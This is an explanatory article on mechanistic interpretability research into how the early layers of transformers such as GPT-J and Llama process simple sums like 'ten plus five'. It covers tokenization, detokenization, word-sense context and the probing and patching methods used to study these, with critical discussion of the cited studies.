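# How the early layers of a transformer process a sum such as "ten plus five"

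## How a prompt such as "ten plus five" enters a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, roughly every word or word fragment, that might come next. A model that receives "ten plus five is" and gives "fifteen" the highest probability has answered the sum without using a calculator or writing out any steps. The model processes the text through a few dozen layers to produce the answer. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from 2021, has 28 layers, and Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, has 32.

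Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, have examined how both models process simple sums. The early layers are those that run before information about the operands (the numbers to be added) reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The depth at which this happens varies between models. Most of the experiments use numerals, such as "10", rather than number words, such as "ten", and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

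### Tokens and embeddings

Before the network runs, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, units that each have an entry in the model's vocabulary. The network receives these tokens rather than letters. The text "ten plus five is" normally becomes four tokens, "ten", " plus", " five" and " is", with each space belonging to the word after it. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens, which the early layers then have to combine. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces this process in twelve models.

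Tokenizers vary more in how they split numerals. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J has a single token for each number from 0 to 361, and Llama 3.1 8B for each number from 0 to 999. Google's Gemma 2 2B splits every number into digits, so "327" becomes three tokens. Most researchers avoid this complication by using small numbers. For example, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) drew their operands from 1 to 300 in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*.

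For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that it learned in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The lookup ignores context, so "ten" starts with the same vector in "ten plus five" as in "ten green bottles". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study of brain recordings, makes use of this by taking the input embedding to represent a word without context and the vector from layer 20 to represent the word combined with the preceding story. "Ten" and "10" also have separate vectors, and any similarity between them has to come from training.

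### What a layer adds

From here on the vector at each position changes layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. A layer can cancel part of the stream by adding its negative, but it does not start afresh, and what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something removes it. For one position t in the prompt, Stolfo and colleagues write the step as

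h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

- h(l−1) is the vector at position t on its way into layer l. For the first layer this is the embedding, h(0).
- a(l) is the output of the layer's attention. It depends on the vectors at positions 1 to t, and it is the only term through which one token can affect another.
- m(l) is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on position t alone.
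- h(l) is the vector that leaves the layer and enters the next one.

Layer numbers in the formula start at 1, which leaves 0 for the embedding. Layers are usually numbered from 0, so GPT-J's layers run from 0 to 27.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, 16 per layer in GPT-J. At the position of " is", each head compares the vector there with the vectors at every position up to that point and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. One head might put 0.6 on "ten" and 0.3 on " five". The head multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, which extracts part of its content, takes the weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at " is". Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine which tokens the information comes from, are separate from the two matrices, which determine what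 the head copies.

The MLP computes m(l) = W_proj σ(W_fc h(l−1)). The matrix W_fc maps the vector to a larger set of units, the nonlinear function σ acts on each unit, and W_proj maps the result back to the original size. This is GPT-J's version, in which attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the equation with h(l−1) + a(l) as the MLP's input, as in the Llama models, so the MLP also receives the attention output from the same layer.

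This determines where arithmetic could begin. In layer 0 of GPT-J, the MLP receives the bare embedding, so its output at "ten" is the same in every text, and it can only add information about that word. The first MLP that could combine a ten with a five is in layer 1 of GPT-J, but in layer 0 of Llama 3 8B.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at " is" by the unembedding matrix. This produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. It predicts the answer from this one vector, so information at "ten" or " five" can affect the answer only if attention moves it to " is".

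### What each position can draw on

Attention in these models runs in one direction only. Before a head computes its weights, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and the weight of that token becomes zero. The reason lies in training, where the model predicts every next token of a text at once, and a position with access to the following token could simply copy it. For the sum, the mask has these consequences:

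| Position | Tokens it can draw on | What its vector could hold |
|---|---|---|
| ten | ten | the number 10, but nothing about a sum |
| plus | ten, plus | an addition that starts from 10 |
| five | ten, plus, five | both operands, the operator and, in principle, 15 |
| is | ten, plus, five, is | all of the above, and the cue that an answer comes next |

In every layer, the vector at "ten" is therefore the same whether the text continues with "plus five", "minus five" or "green bottles", so the processing at that position cannot be specific to adding five.

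At the position of " five", all the parts of the sum are available, and attention can combine them in the first layer. The model could therefore compute 15 there, well before it has to predict the answer at " is". But the text might have continued "ten plus five hundred", and then 15 would be useless. The architecture allows the model to compute the sum at " five" or to wait, so only an experiment can show which it does. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B.

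The table omits the special start token that Llama models place before the text. Every position can attend to this token. It holds no information about the sum, but Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to it severely damaged the model's performance, so they kept that attention in place in all their experiments.

### Three jobs for the early layers

Before the model can add anything at " is", the early layers have to determine what each token means. "Plus" can be an arithmetic operator or a word for an advantage, and "ten" without a space in front can be the end of a longer word. The early layers also have to put the numbers in a usable form. The position of "ten" in the vocabulary list is unrelated to its numerical value, so the model has to recover from the vector that ten is twice five, or that it ends in a zero. Finally, information about the operands has to reach the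 last token.

Stolfo and colleagues proposed a rough outline of this process, based on experiments on GPT-J with questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". In their account, early layers process numbers and operators at their own positions, attention carries the relevant information to the end of the prompt, and later MLPs there produce the result. They found the same pattern in three other models of 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. The outline covers where the large effects occur, but not exactly what the early layers do to a number before attention moves the information.

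### Four tools

Nobody can read 4,096 numbers by eye. Researchers use four main tools to find out what a vector contains and what it does.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden vector. To look for the value of the first operand, they would run "two plus five is", "nine plus five is" and many similar prompts, and save the vector at the first word after, for example, layer 2. They would then fit a formula such as ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the vector and w and b are the probe's parameters, with a target of 2 for "two" and 9 for "nine". If the fitted formula then returns 10 for "ten", the value can be read from the vector at that point. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which trains only the probe and keeps the original model frozen.

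The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, which is normally used only after the last layer, to a vector from an intermediate layer. Applied to the vector at " is" after each layer, it might show "fifteen" becoming the top-ranked token somewhere in the second half of the model. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest halfway through, and that information the model relies on may not appear as a top-ranked token. This is a serious limitation for early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) documents that in two older models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. Even if the lens keeps returning "five" at " five", the vector there may also hold the ten and the plus. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, which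 gives better predictions but makes the method more like a probe.

Activation patching is an experiment on the model itself, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). For this prompt, an experimenter runs "ten plus five is" and saves the vector at "ten" after layer 3, then runs "two plus five is" and replaces the vector at "two" after the same layer with the saved one. If the answer moves from "seven" towards "fifteen", the saved vector held the operand in a form that the rest of the model uses. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the operand affects the answer and when it stops doing so.

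The direction of the swap matters. Copying a vector from the intact run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the altered prompt is "two plus one is", restoring only "ten" produces ten plus one, which gives "eleven" at best, so a researcher who looks only for "fifteen" will wrongly conclude that "ten" is irrelevant. Replacing "ten" with its altered counterpart in the intact run, however, ruins the answer.

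Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above contain "plus", so patching won't reveal the components that process the operator unless one prompt uses "minus" instead. Stolfo and colleagues changed the operands in one version and the operator in another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the metric and the way the prompt is altered can lead to different conclusions about which components are important. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the change in the logit of the right answer, while Stolfo and colleagues measured relative changes in probability.

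Mean ablation removes information instead of swapping it. It replaces the vector at "ten" with the average of the vectors at the first word of "two plus five is", "nine plus five is" and so on. This average represents roughly "some number at the start of a sum". If the model still answers "fifteen", the rest of the computation did not depend on the removed information. The choice of prompts to average over determines what is removed. Mamidanna and colleagues average only over prompts that have the same token at that position, so the vector at " five" still represents five and loses only what it has picked up from the particular number before it.

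Ablation can understate a component's importance, because other components sometimes compensate when it is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups restored about 70% of what was lost.

### Readable information and used information

A probe that returns 15 from the vector at " five" does not show that the model has done the sum there. The model may only have gathered the two operands in that vector, since even a linear probe can add them. If weights w₁ extract the ten from the vector and weights w₂ extract the five, then a probe with weights w₁ + w₂ returns 15.

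Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) ran into this problem in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, which studies Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers. They gave the model three-digit sums in numerals and trained probes at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct result. In the last layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time on a set of sums that the model itself got wrong about half the time. To check whether the probes had learned to add, the researchers probed layer 5 for the operands. Probes there could read individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not predict the sum well. The operands alone were evidently not enough, so later layers must have contributed something about the result. The researchers think the probes sharpen partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into output, and they do not claim that the model has a clean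 copy of the correct answer.

The same experiment also gives an example of information that is readable but unused, or at least not fully used. Belinkov attributes the general problem to how probes work. Researchers train the model on one task and the probe on another, and nothing in the procedure ties the probe's success to the model's predictions. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The same mistake is possible with numbers. Small numbers are far more common in text than large ones, so a probe that seems to measure size could be measuring frequency.

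*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that reads from Gemma 2 9B whether a statement is true. The study split the probe into component features and compared the ones that mattered to the probe with the ones that mattered to the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that mattered to both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Truthfulness is a much vaguer property than the value of a number, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to arithmetic, but a probe for a number's value still needs to be tested for whether the model uses the features the probe reads.

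Controls address a narrower worry, that the probe learned the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the vector. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label and trained the probe on those labels. In this prompt, "ten" might get the label 7 and "five" the label 31. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on an older language model called ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, even though both probes did about equally well on the real labels.

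When memorizing does not help, random labels should reduce a probe's accuracy to chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), for example, probes sorted questions into three classes according to the state of the evidence the model had been given, with 69% to 91% accuracy across 13 models. With shuffled labels, the average fell to 33%, which is chance for three classes.

Testing a probe on numbers left out of its training ensures that it can't succeed by memorizing. If "ten" is left out, the probe can only identify it reliably through a pattern that its vector shares with those of the training numbers. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran this test on both number words and numerals, training on 80% of the numbers in a range and testing on the remaining 20%. The probes succeeded with vectors from the pretrained models of the time but failed with random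 vectors, which share no such pattern.

The embedding table has exactly one vector for each number, so a probe has to be tested on numbers it wasn't trained on. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) probed the embeddings of the numerals 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They split the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe that had not been trained on it. Accuracy was close to perfect in most models, but zero when they assigned the embeddings to the wrong numbers or used random vectors. This is about as strong as probing evidence gets, but it shows only that a number can be read from its embedding, not that the model uses that information.

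To show that a model uses the information in a number's vector, researchers have to change the vector and check the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a geometric description to GPT-J's number vectors and patched the fitted vectors back into the model, which largely restored the right answer. A description fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Kadlčík and colleagues found that their probe misread four numerals in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999), and they adjusted those four embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. They call the scale of the experiment anecdotal because there were only four tokens to repair.

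## Building word meanings from tokens in Llama 2 7B and other models

The model can look up a single vector for "ten", but when the tokenizer splits a rarer word, the model has a vector for each piece and none for the whole word. Detokenization combines these vectors into one for the word. Causal masking lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the combined vector has to form at the last piece or later.

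Tokenizers can also split numbers into pieces. GPT-J uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, which first separates letters from punctuation, so "twenty-five" takes at least three tokens: "twenty", the hyphen and "five". Llama 3 splits long numerals into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so "1234" becomes "123" and "4". Gemma 2 2B splits the same numeral into four single digits. A word such as "seventeen" takes one token if the model's vocabulary contains it and two or more otherwise.

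Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, illustrate the process with "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". On their account, the model handles it roughly like this:

1. It looks up three embeddings. The one for "appiness" is the same whatever comes before it, so nothing at that position yet distinguishes "unhappiness" from "happiness".
2. In the first few layers, attention heads at "appiness" put a lot of weight on "un" and "h" and add information about them to the residual stream.
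3. MLPs at "appiness" respond to the combination by adding a vector that stands for the whole word.
4. Later layers work with the vector at "appiness" and pay little attention to the two earlier pieces.

### Evidence that models rebuild whole words

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers that Meta released in 2023. They first tested whether its vectors distinguish real words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple probe then classified the vector at the last token as real or nonsense, based on the four most similar vectors in its training set. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached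 only 61%, so the probe depended on having the complete word and not just familiar combinations of tokens.

They then tried to recover the word itself. They split words that are normally one token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", so that they had an intact version for comparison. At each layer, they checked which entry in the embedding table was closest to the vector at the last piece. This variant of the logit lens uses the input embeddings because the aim is to find the current word, not the next one. The original word began to come up often at layer 8, and at layer 15 it was the closest entry more than 80% of the time. For misspelled words, this rate peaked at about 40%.

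Words that naturally take several tokens have no entry in the table. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes, in which they inserted the vector from the last token into a new prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word. Either the model has no single representation of those words or this method can't detect it.

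Deletion experiments showed that the MLPs matter. The researchers deleted the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which were in about 5% of layers. In a test with words such as "eat" + "ing", they could then recover the word 18% of the time, down from 85%. They also split country names and asked the model for the capitals. Deleting the matching outputs reduced accuracy from 88% to 41%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs reduced it to 74%. The attention weights also fit this account. In two-token words, attention from the last token to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then dropped by up to 90%.

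### Separating attention from the MLP

These experiments cover whole layers or types of component. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* narrows the process down to particular components of Llama 2 7B by comparing pairs of split words. It takes 8,933 English words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary and splits each in two. The cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word, both taken after layer 30, measures whether the model has rebuilt the word. The study calls this similarity canonicity.

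Some splits work much better than others. With "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts nearly the same next words as after "advanced". With "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The top prediction matched that for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and 24% of the time among the fifth with the lowest.

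The study pairs a successful split with a failed one that shares a piece. "Po" + "or" gives a vector close to that of "poor", with a similarity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" reaches only 0.48 for "error". Both end in "or", so the embedding at the last position is the same, and any difference there must come from the information that attention moves from the first piece. Other pairs share the first piece, such as "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51), which both begin with "fo". In these pairs, nearly the same information is available to attention, so a difference in the outcome must come from how the model processes the last piece.

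The experiment copies one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run. It then measures how much closer the final vector gets to the successful word:

gap closed = (c_patched − c_failed) / (c_successful − c_failed)

- c_failed is the similarity of the unaltered failed run to the successful word, for instance of "err" + "or" to "poor".
- c_patched is the same similarity after the swap.
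- c_successful is the similarity that the successful run itself reaches.

For pairs that share their last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. This closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component did. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed 8%. Swaps in layer 0 had no effect, so the important transfer happens in layer 1, the model's second layer.

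For pairs that share their first piece, the same swap closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. The two results support a two-stage process in which attention delivers information about the first piece and the MLP then combines it with the last piece.

Most of the attention effect comes from three heads, which together close 39% of the gap. Their effect depends on what they copy from the first piece, while swapping their attention weights makes almost no difference. Their output points only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word (average cosine similarity 0.053), so they evidently produce something specific to the first piece that the MLP can use, rather than a finished word.

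Removing the output of layer 1's MLP at the last piece lowered the similarity to the intact word from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the output of layer 0's MLP lowered it by a similar amount, while removals from layer 4 onwards had little effect. The study also multiplied the layer 1 output by factors between 0 and 4. Similarity rose smoothly up to a factor of 1 and then declined. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* takes this as ruling out the view, favoured by Kaplan and colleagues, that the MLP retrieves a word from a store. But scaling only changes how strongly the MLP's output enters the residual stream. A retrieved vector at half strength would probably also give a partial result, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the MLP produced the vector.

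The two studies also measure different things, and their results point to different layers, layer 1 in one and layers 5 to 15 in the other. A swap at layer 1 works if the vector contains enough information for later layers to complete the word. The comparison with the embedding table succeeds only once the vector closely resembles the word's embedding, and Patchscopes succeeds once the model can use the vector as an input. The model can combine the tokens in layer 1 and still need several more layers to produce a vector that passes the other two tests.

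Attention in layer 1 does much less when the words are already whole. In a control experiment with ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying layer 1's attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. A prompt such as "ten plus five" resembles the control, so this mechanism probably contributes little to processing it.

### Longer words and other models

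When a word has more than two tokens, the middle ones pass information along. "Anticipation" splits into "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "participation" into "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", so only the first token distinguishes them, and it is three positions before the last. Even so, Llama 2 7B needs only a few more layers for longer words. The vector at the last token closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words.

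To check that the middle pieces take part, the study replaced their vectors in a successful run with those from the failed run. The tokens at these positions are the same in both runs, so the swap removes only what the vectors had picked up from the first piece. Similarity at the end dropped by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later with each step along the word. The last piece can evidently also get information directly from the first, since the drops would otherwise be much larger.

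*Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports the same two stages in all twelve models tested, but over different depths. The table gives the paper's figures for the first layer at which the vector at the last piece closes 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position method | Total layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
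| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
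| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The fast models differ from the slow ones in how they represent the order of tokens. Models with learned absolute positions add a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. Rotary models rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance. In the study's summary, rotary models need 1 to 5 layers and models with learned absolute positions need 5 to 10. For two-token words alone, the rotary models need only layers 1 to 3.

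GPT-J and OPT 6.7B make a useful comparison because they are similar in size and use the same type of tokenizer. GPT-J reaches the threshold at layer 1 and OPT 6.7B at layer 10. Layer 1 is the first layer in GPT-J whose MLP can receive information from another position, so the model could hardly reach the threshold sooner. The two models differ in other ways, including their training data, but across the twelve models only the position method matches the split. The study suggests that a rotary head can identify the preceding token immediately, while a head with absolute positions first has to determine which token that is. This explanation fits the data, but the study did not test it.

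The outcome is also readable early on. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* ranks split words by their final similarity to the intact word and takes the top and bottom fifths as successes and failures. The probe is the difference between the average vector of each group:

d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖

The probe scores a new word by how far its vector at the last piece extends in direction d. The study reports the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe trained on isolated words and tested on different words in sentences still reached 0.91, and shuffling the labels reduced AUROC to chance. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from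 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. The test leaves out the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to distinguish, so the probe would do worse on words in general.

### Detokenization in the weights of GPT-2

All these results depend on which words the researchers fed into the model. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided this by examining the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, without running any text through it. They broke the attention score in layer 0 into six terms. The term that depends only on the two tokens is

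T = e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

- e_i is the embedding of the current token and e_j that of an earlier one.
- W is the matrix with which the head compares two tokens.
- σ_i and σ_j scale the two vectors to a standard size.

The researchers could therefore fix a current token and compute its score with every token in the vocabulary. For "iens", head 7 gave the highest score out of 50,257 tokens to "sap" and the second highest to "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", it gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the mechanism also applies to whole words. More generally, head 7's scores identified token pairs that often occur together in web text with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.40 for head 1, which mainly matches a token with itself.

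Other terms in the score depend on position and are higher for nearby tokens. A head that attends most to tokens that are both close and likely partners would do much of what the first stage of detokenization requires. But Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that a word with its own token doesn't need this step, and they leave how the model switches it off to later research. Their analysis also covers only one layer. In the larger GPT-2 models, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that only 2.3% of the gap had closed after layer 1, so the first layer's attention pattern is probably only the start of the process.

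### Numbers in several tokens

Neither *Inside the LLM Word Factory* nor Kaplan and colleagues report separate results for number words or numerals, so applying their findings to "twenty-five" would be a guess. The paired design compares a split word with its intact version, so it cannot cover words that always take several tokens.

The causal mask prevents the vector at each token from reflecting later tokens. At "twenty", the model cannot yet represent 25, because the text might continue with "-one" or "miles". Llama 3 splits "1234" into "123" and "4". The "123" stands for 1,230 only because one more digit follows, and the vector at "123" can't reflect that. If the model forms a representation of 1,234, it has to do so at "4" or later, by combining the pieces as 10 × 123 + 4.

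Combining the digits of a number is a different task from recognizing "unhappiness". A model could learn a representation for each common word, but hardly for every long number. It would need a rule for place value to combine the digits, or it could leave them separate. Leaving them separate is at least possible, since Sun and colleagues could still use probes to read individual digits in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The model may also have a combined representation of each operand, but if so, it had not replaced the digits.

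### "Plus" as an operator and as an ordinary word

A word that is a single token can still have several senses, and only context can distinguish "plus" in "ten plus five" from "plus" in "the location is a plus". The "ten" before it isn't quite enough, because "ten plus" might continue with "years of experience". Unless earlier words such as "how much is" make the meaning clear, the vector at "plus" can at most represent addition as the likely meaning. There is better evidence at the position of "five", where the whole phrase "ten plus five" is available.

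Models that predict the next word must represent the current word and also prepare to predict a different one. In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that the lower layers of Llama 2 captured word meaning better, while the higher layers were mainly responsible for prediction. In models such as BERT, which fill in missing words using context from both sides, the higher layers represent word meaning better.

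*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) provides more detailed evidence. The researchers gave three models pairs of sentences that use a word such as "bank" in different senses, and measured the cosine distance between the word's vectors in the two sentences at every layer. A distance of 0 means that the vectors point in the same direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the median distance was 0.48 in layers 0 to 6, 0.55 in layers 7 to 16 and 0.48 after that. Qwen2.5 32B, which has 64 layers, had a clearer peak, with medians of 0.38 in its early layers, 0.63 in its middle layers and 0.42 in its late layers. GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern.

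For comparison, the researchers measured the distance for words that keep their meaning when a sentence changes order, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's early layers, this distance was 0.11, less than a quarter of the distance for ambiguous words. This suggests that context strongly affects an ambiguous word's vector within the first seven layers.

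It does not show that the difference is one of meaning. The reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences about banks have different words around "bank". Two different sentences about money might also produce a large distance, but Scott and colleagues did not include that comparison. Some of their pairs can't produce any difference. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", and the mask keeps later words from affecting the vectors there, so those vectors are identical in every layer.

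Scott and colleagues also swapped the vectors between contexts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of the ten most likely next tokens that matched the other context was about 0.3 after a swap in the early layers, 0.75 in the middle ones and 0.95 in the late ones. The sense may already be present in the early layers despite the weak effect, since later layers can still draw on the unaltered words before the swapped one. The strong late effect is not very informative either, because a swap just before the output step leaves the model little opportunity to change the result. Their example of a suitable pair is also puzzling, because "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" again differ only after the ambiguous word, so a swap at "bank" should do nothing.

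A peak in the middle layers could also have a simpler cause, the loss of information about the input token. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the input token from its vector at each layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Two uses of "bank" share a token, so as information about the token fades, their vectors may move apart even if they contain no more information about the word's sense.

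None of these studies reports a result for "plus", "minus" or "times". The closest words on Scott and colleagues' list are "mean", as in "Calculate the mean of these five numbers", and "count", as in "count to ten", but the published averages don't separate them from the other words. If "plus" behaves like the typical word on that list, its vector begins to reflect the context well before the end of the first quarter of Llama 3.2 3B's layers. To find the layer at which the operator sense becomes readable, researchers would need to train a probe on both uses of the word. Scott and colleagues trained no such probes and leave them to future work.

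## The same sum in words and in digits: Llama 3 on "five plus three" and "5+3"

"Ten plus five" and "10+5" are the same problem but share no tokens. A model could solve them with separate procedures, or it could map both to a common representation and solve them the same way. If the early layers map "ten" and "10" to a common representation, the many findings about numerals probably also apply to "ten" in the layers that follow.

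*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) summarizes psychology's influential triple-code model, in which the human brain holds digits, number words and a sense of magnitude in three formats, each with its own neural basis, and translates between them as needed. If language models also translate between formats, they do so imperfectly. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that they do arithmetic better when numerals appear in scripts and formats common in the training data.

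### Comparing translated sums

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), Wu, Yu and colleagues propose that models map different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese, code and images, into one shared space in their intermediate layers. Their main models for text were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with 32 layers. For arithmetic, they generated 846 additions and 277 multiplications, such as "5+3" and "4*2". The first number has one or two digits, the second is between 1 and 9, and the result is below 100.

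They translated each expression into English and saved the vector at the last token in every layer. This is the vector at "3" for "5+3" and at "three" for "five plus three", and both can contain information from the whole expression. They then computed the cosine similarity between every numeral expression and every word expression, and sorted the pairs into three groups.

| Group | Example | Pairs |
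|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
| Same value in other terms | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "four plus nine" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations had highly similar vectors, but Wu and colleagues point out that this was expected, because the embeddings of "five" and "5" are already close to each other, as are those of "three" and "3". Just adding up the embeddings, without any further processing, would also give similar vectors for the two expressions.

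The second group is more informative because its pairs, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", have no number in common. These pairs were also more similar than pairs with different values, which suggests that the vectors contain some information about the expression's value that does not depend on the notation.

This could be the rough size of the first number rather than the result, 8. If two additions have the same result, their first numbers differ by at most 8, because the second numbers all lie between 1 and 9. In two additions picked at random, the first numbers differ by about 31 on average. Vectors that held only the rough size of the first number would therefore be more alike for additions with the same result than for additions picked at random. Just over half of the reworded pairs consist of two additions, so this could account for much of the effect. Comparing "5+3" with "six plus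 three", where the first numbers are close but the results differ, would help to test this, but Wu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

The group sizes raise another problem. There are exactly 13,293 pairs with equal values including exact translations, and 12,170 without them. If the published averages use the same grouping, about one in twelve pairs in the second group is an exact translation, which raises the group's average. The experiment is decent evidence that both notations share information about magnitude, but weaker evidence that the model has worked out the sum by the last token.

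To see where translations stand out, the researchers subtracted a baseline in each layer l:

advantage(l) = mean similarity of translations − mean similarity of non-translations

The advantage was high in the early to middle layers and then gradually fell to almost zero. In the last layers, "5+3" was hardly closer to "five plus three" than to any other expression in words. This is probably because the late layers prepare the next token, which might be an equals sign after "5+3" and the word "equals" after "five plus three", whatever the numbers are. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

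### The number the model is about to write

In a second experiment from the same study, the model has to predict a number that does not appear in the prompt, such as "3" after "8=5+". Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at "+" and compared the probability of the numeral "3" with that of the word "three". The two were about equally likely until roughly layer 25, after which the numeral dominated. For 100 such prompts, they also plotted the vector's path through the layers of Llama 3 on a plane fitted to the output vectors of ten number words and ten numerals. In the intermediate layers, the path passed through the region of the English number words.

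This result concerns the form in which the model holds its answer before writing it, not how the model represents the operands. Equal probability is also ambiguous in the early layers, because it can mean that the lens detects neither token. When the researchers gave Llama 3 Chinese text, the lens did no better than chance in the early layers at identifying either the next Chinese word or its English translation.

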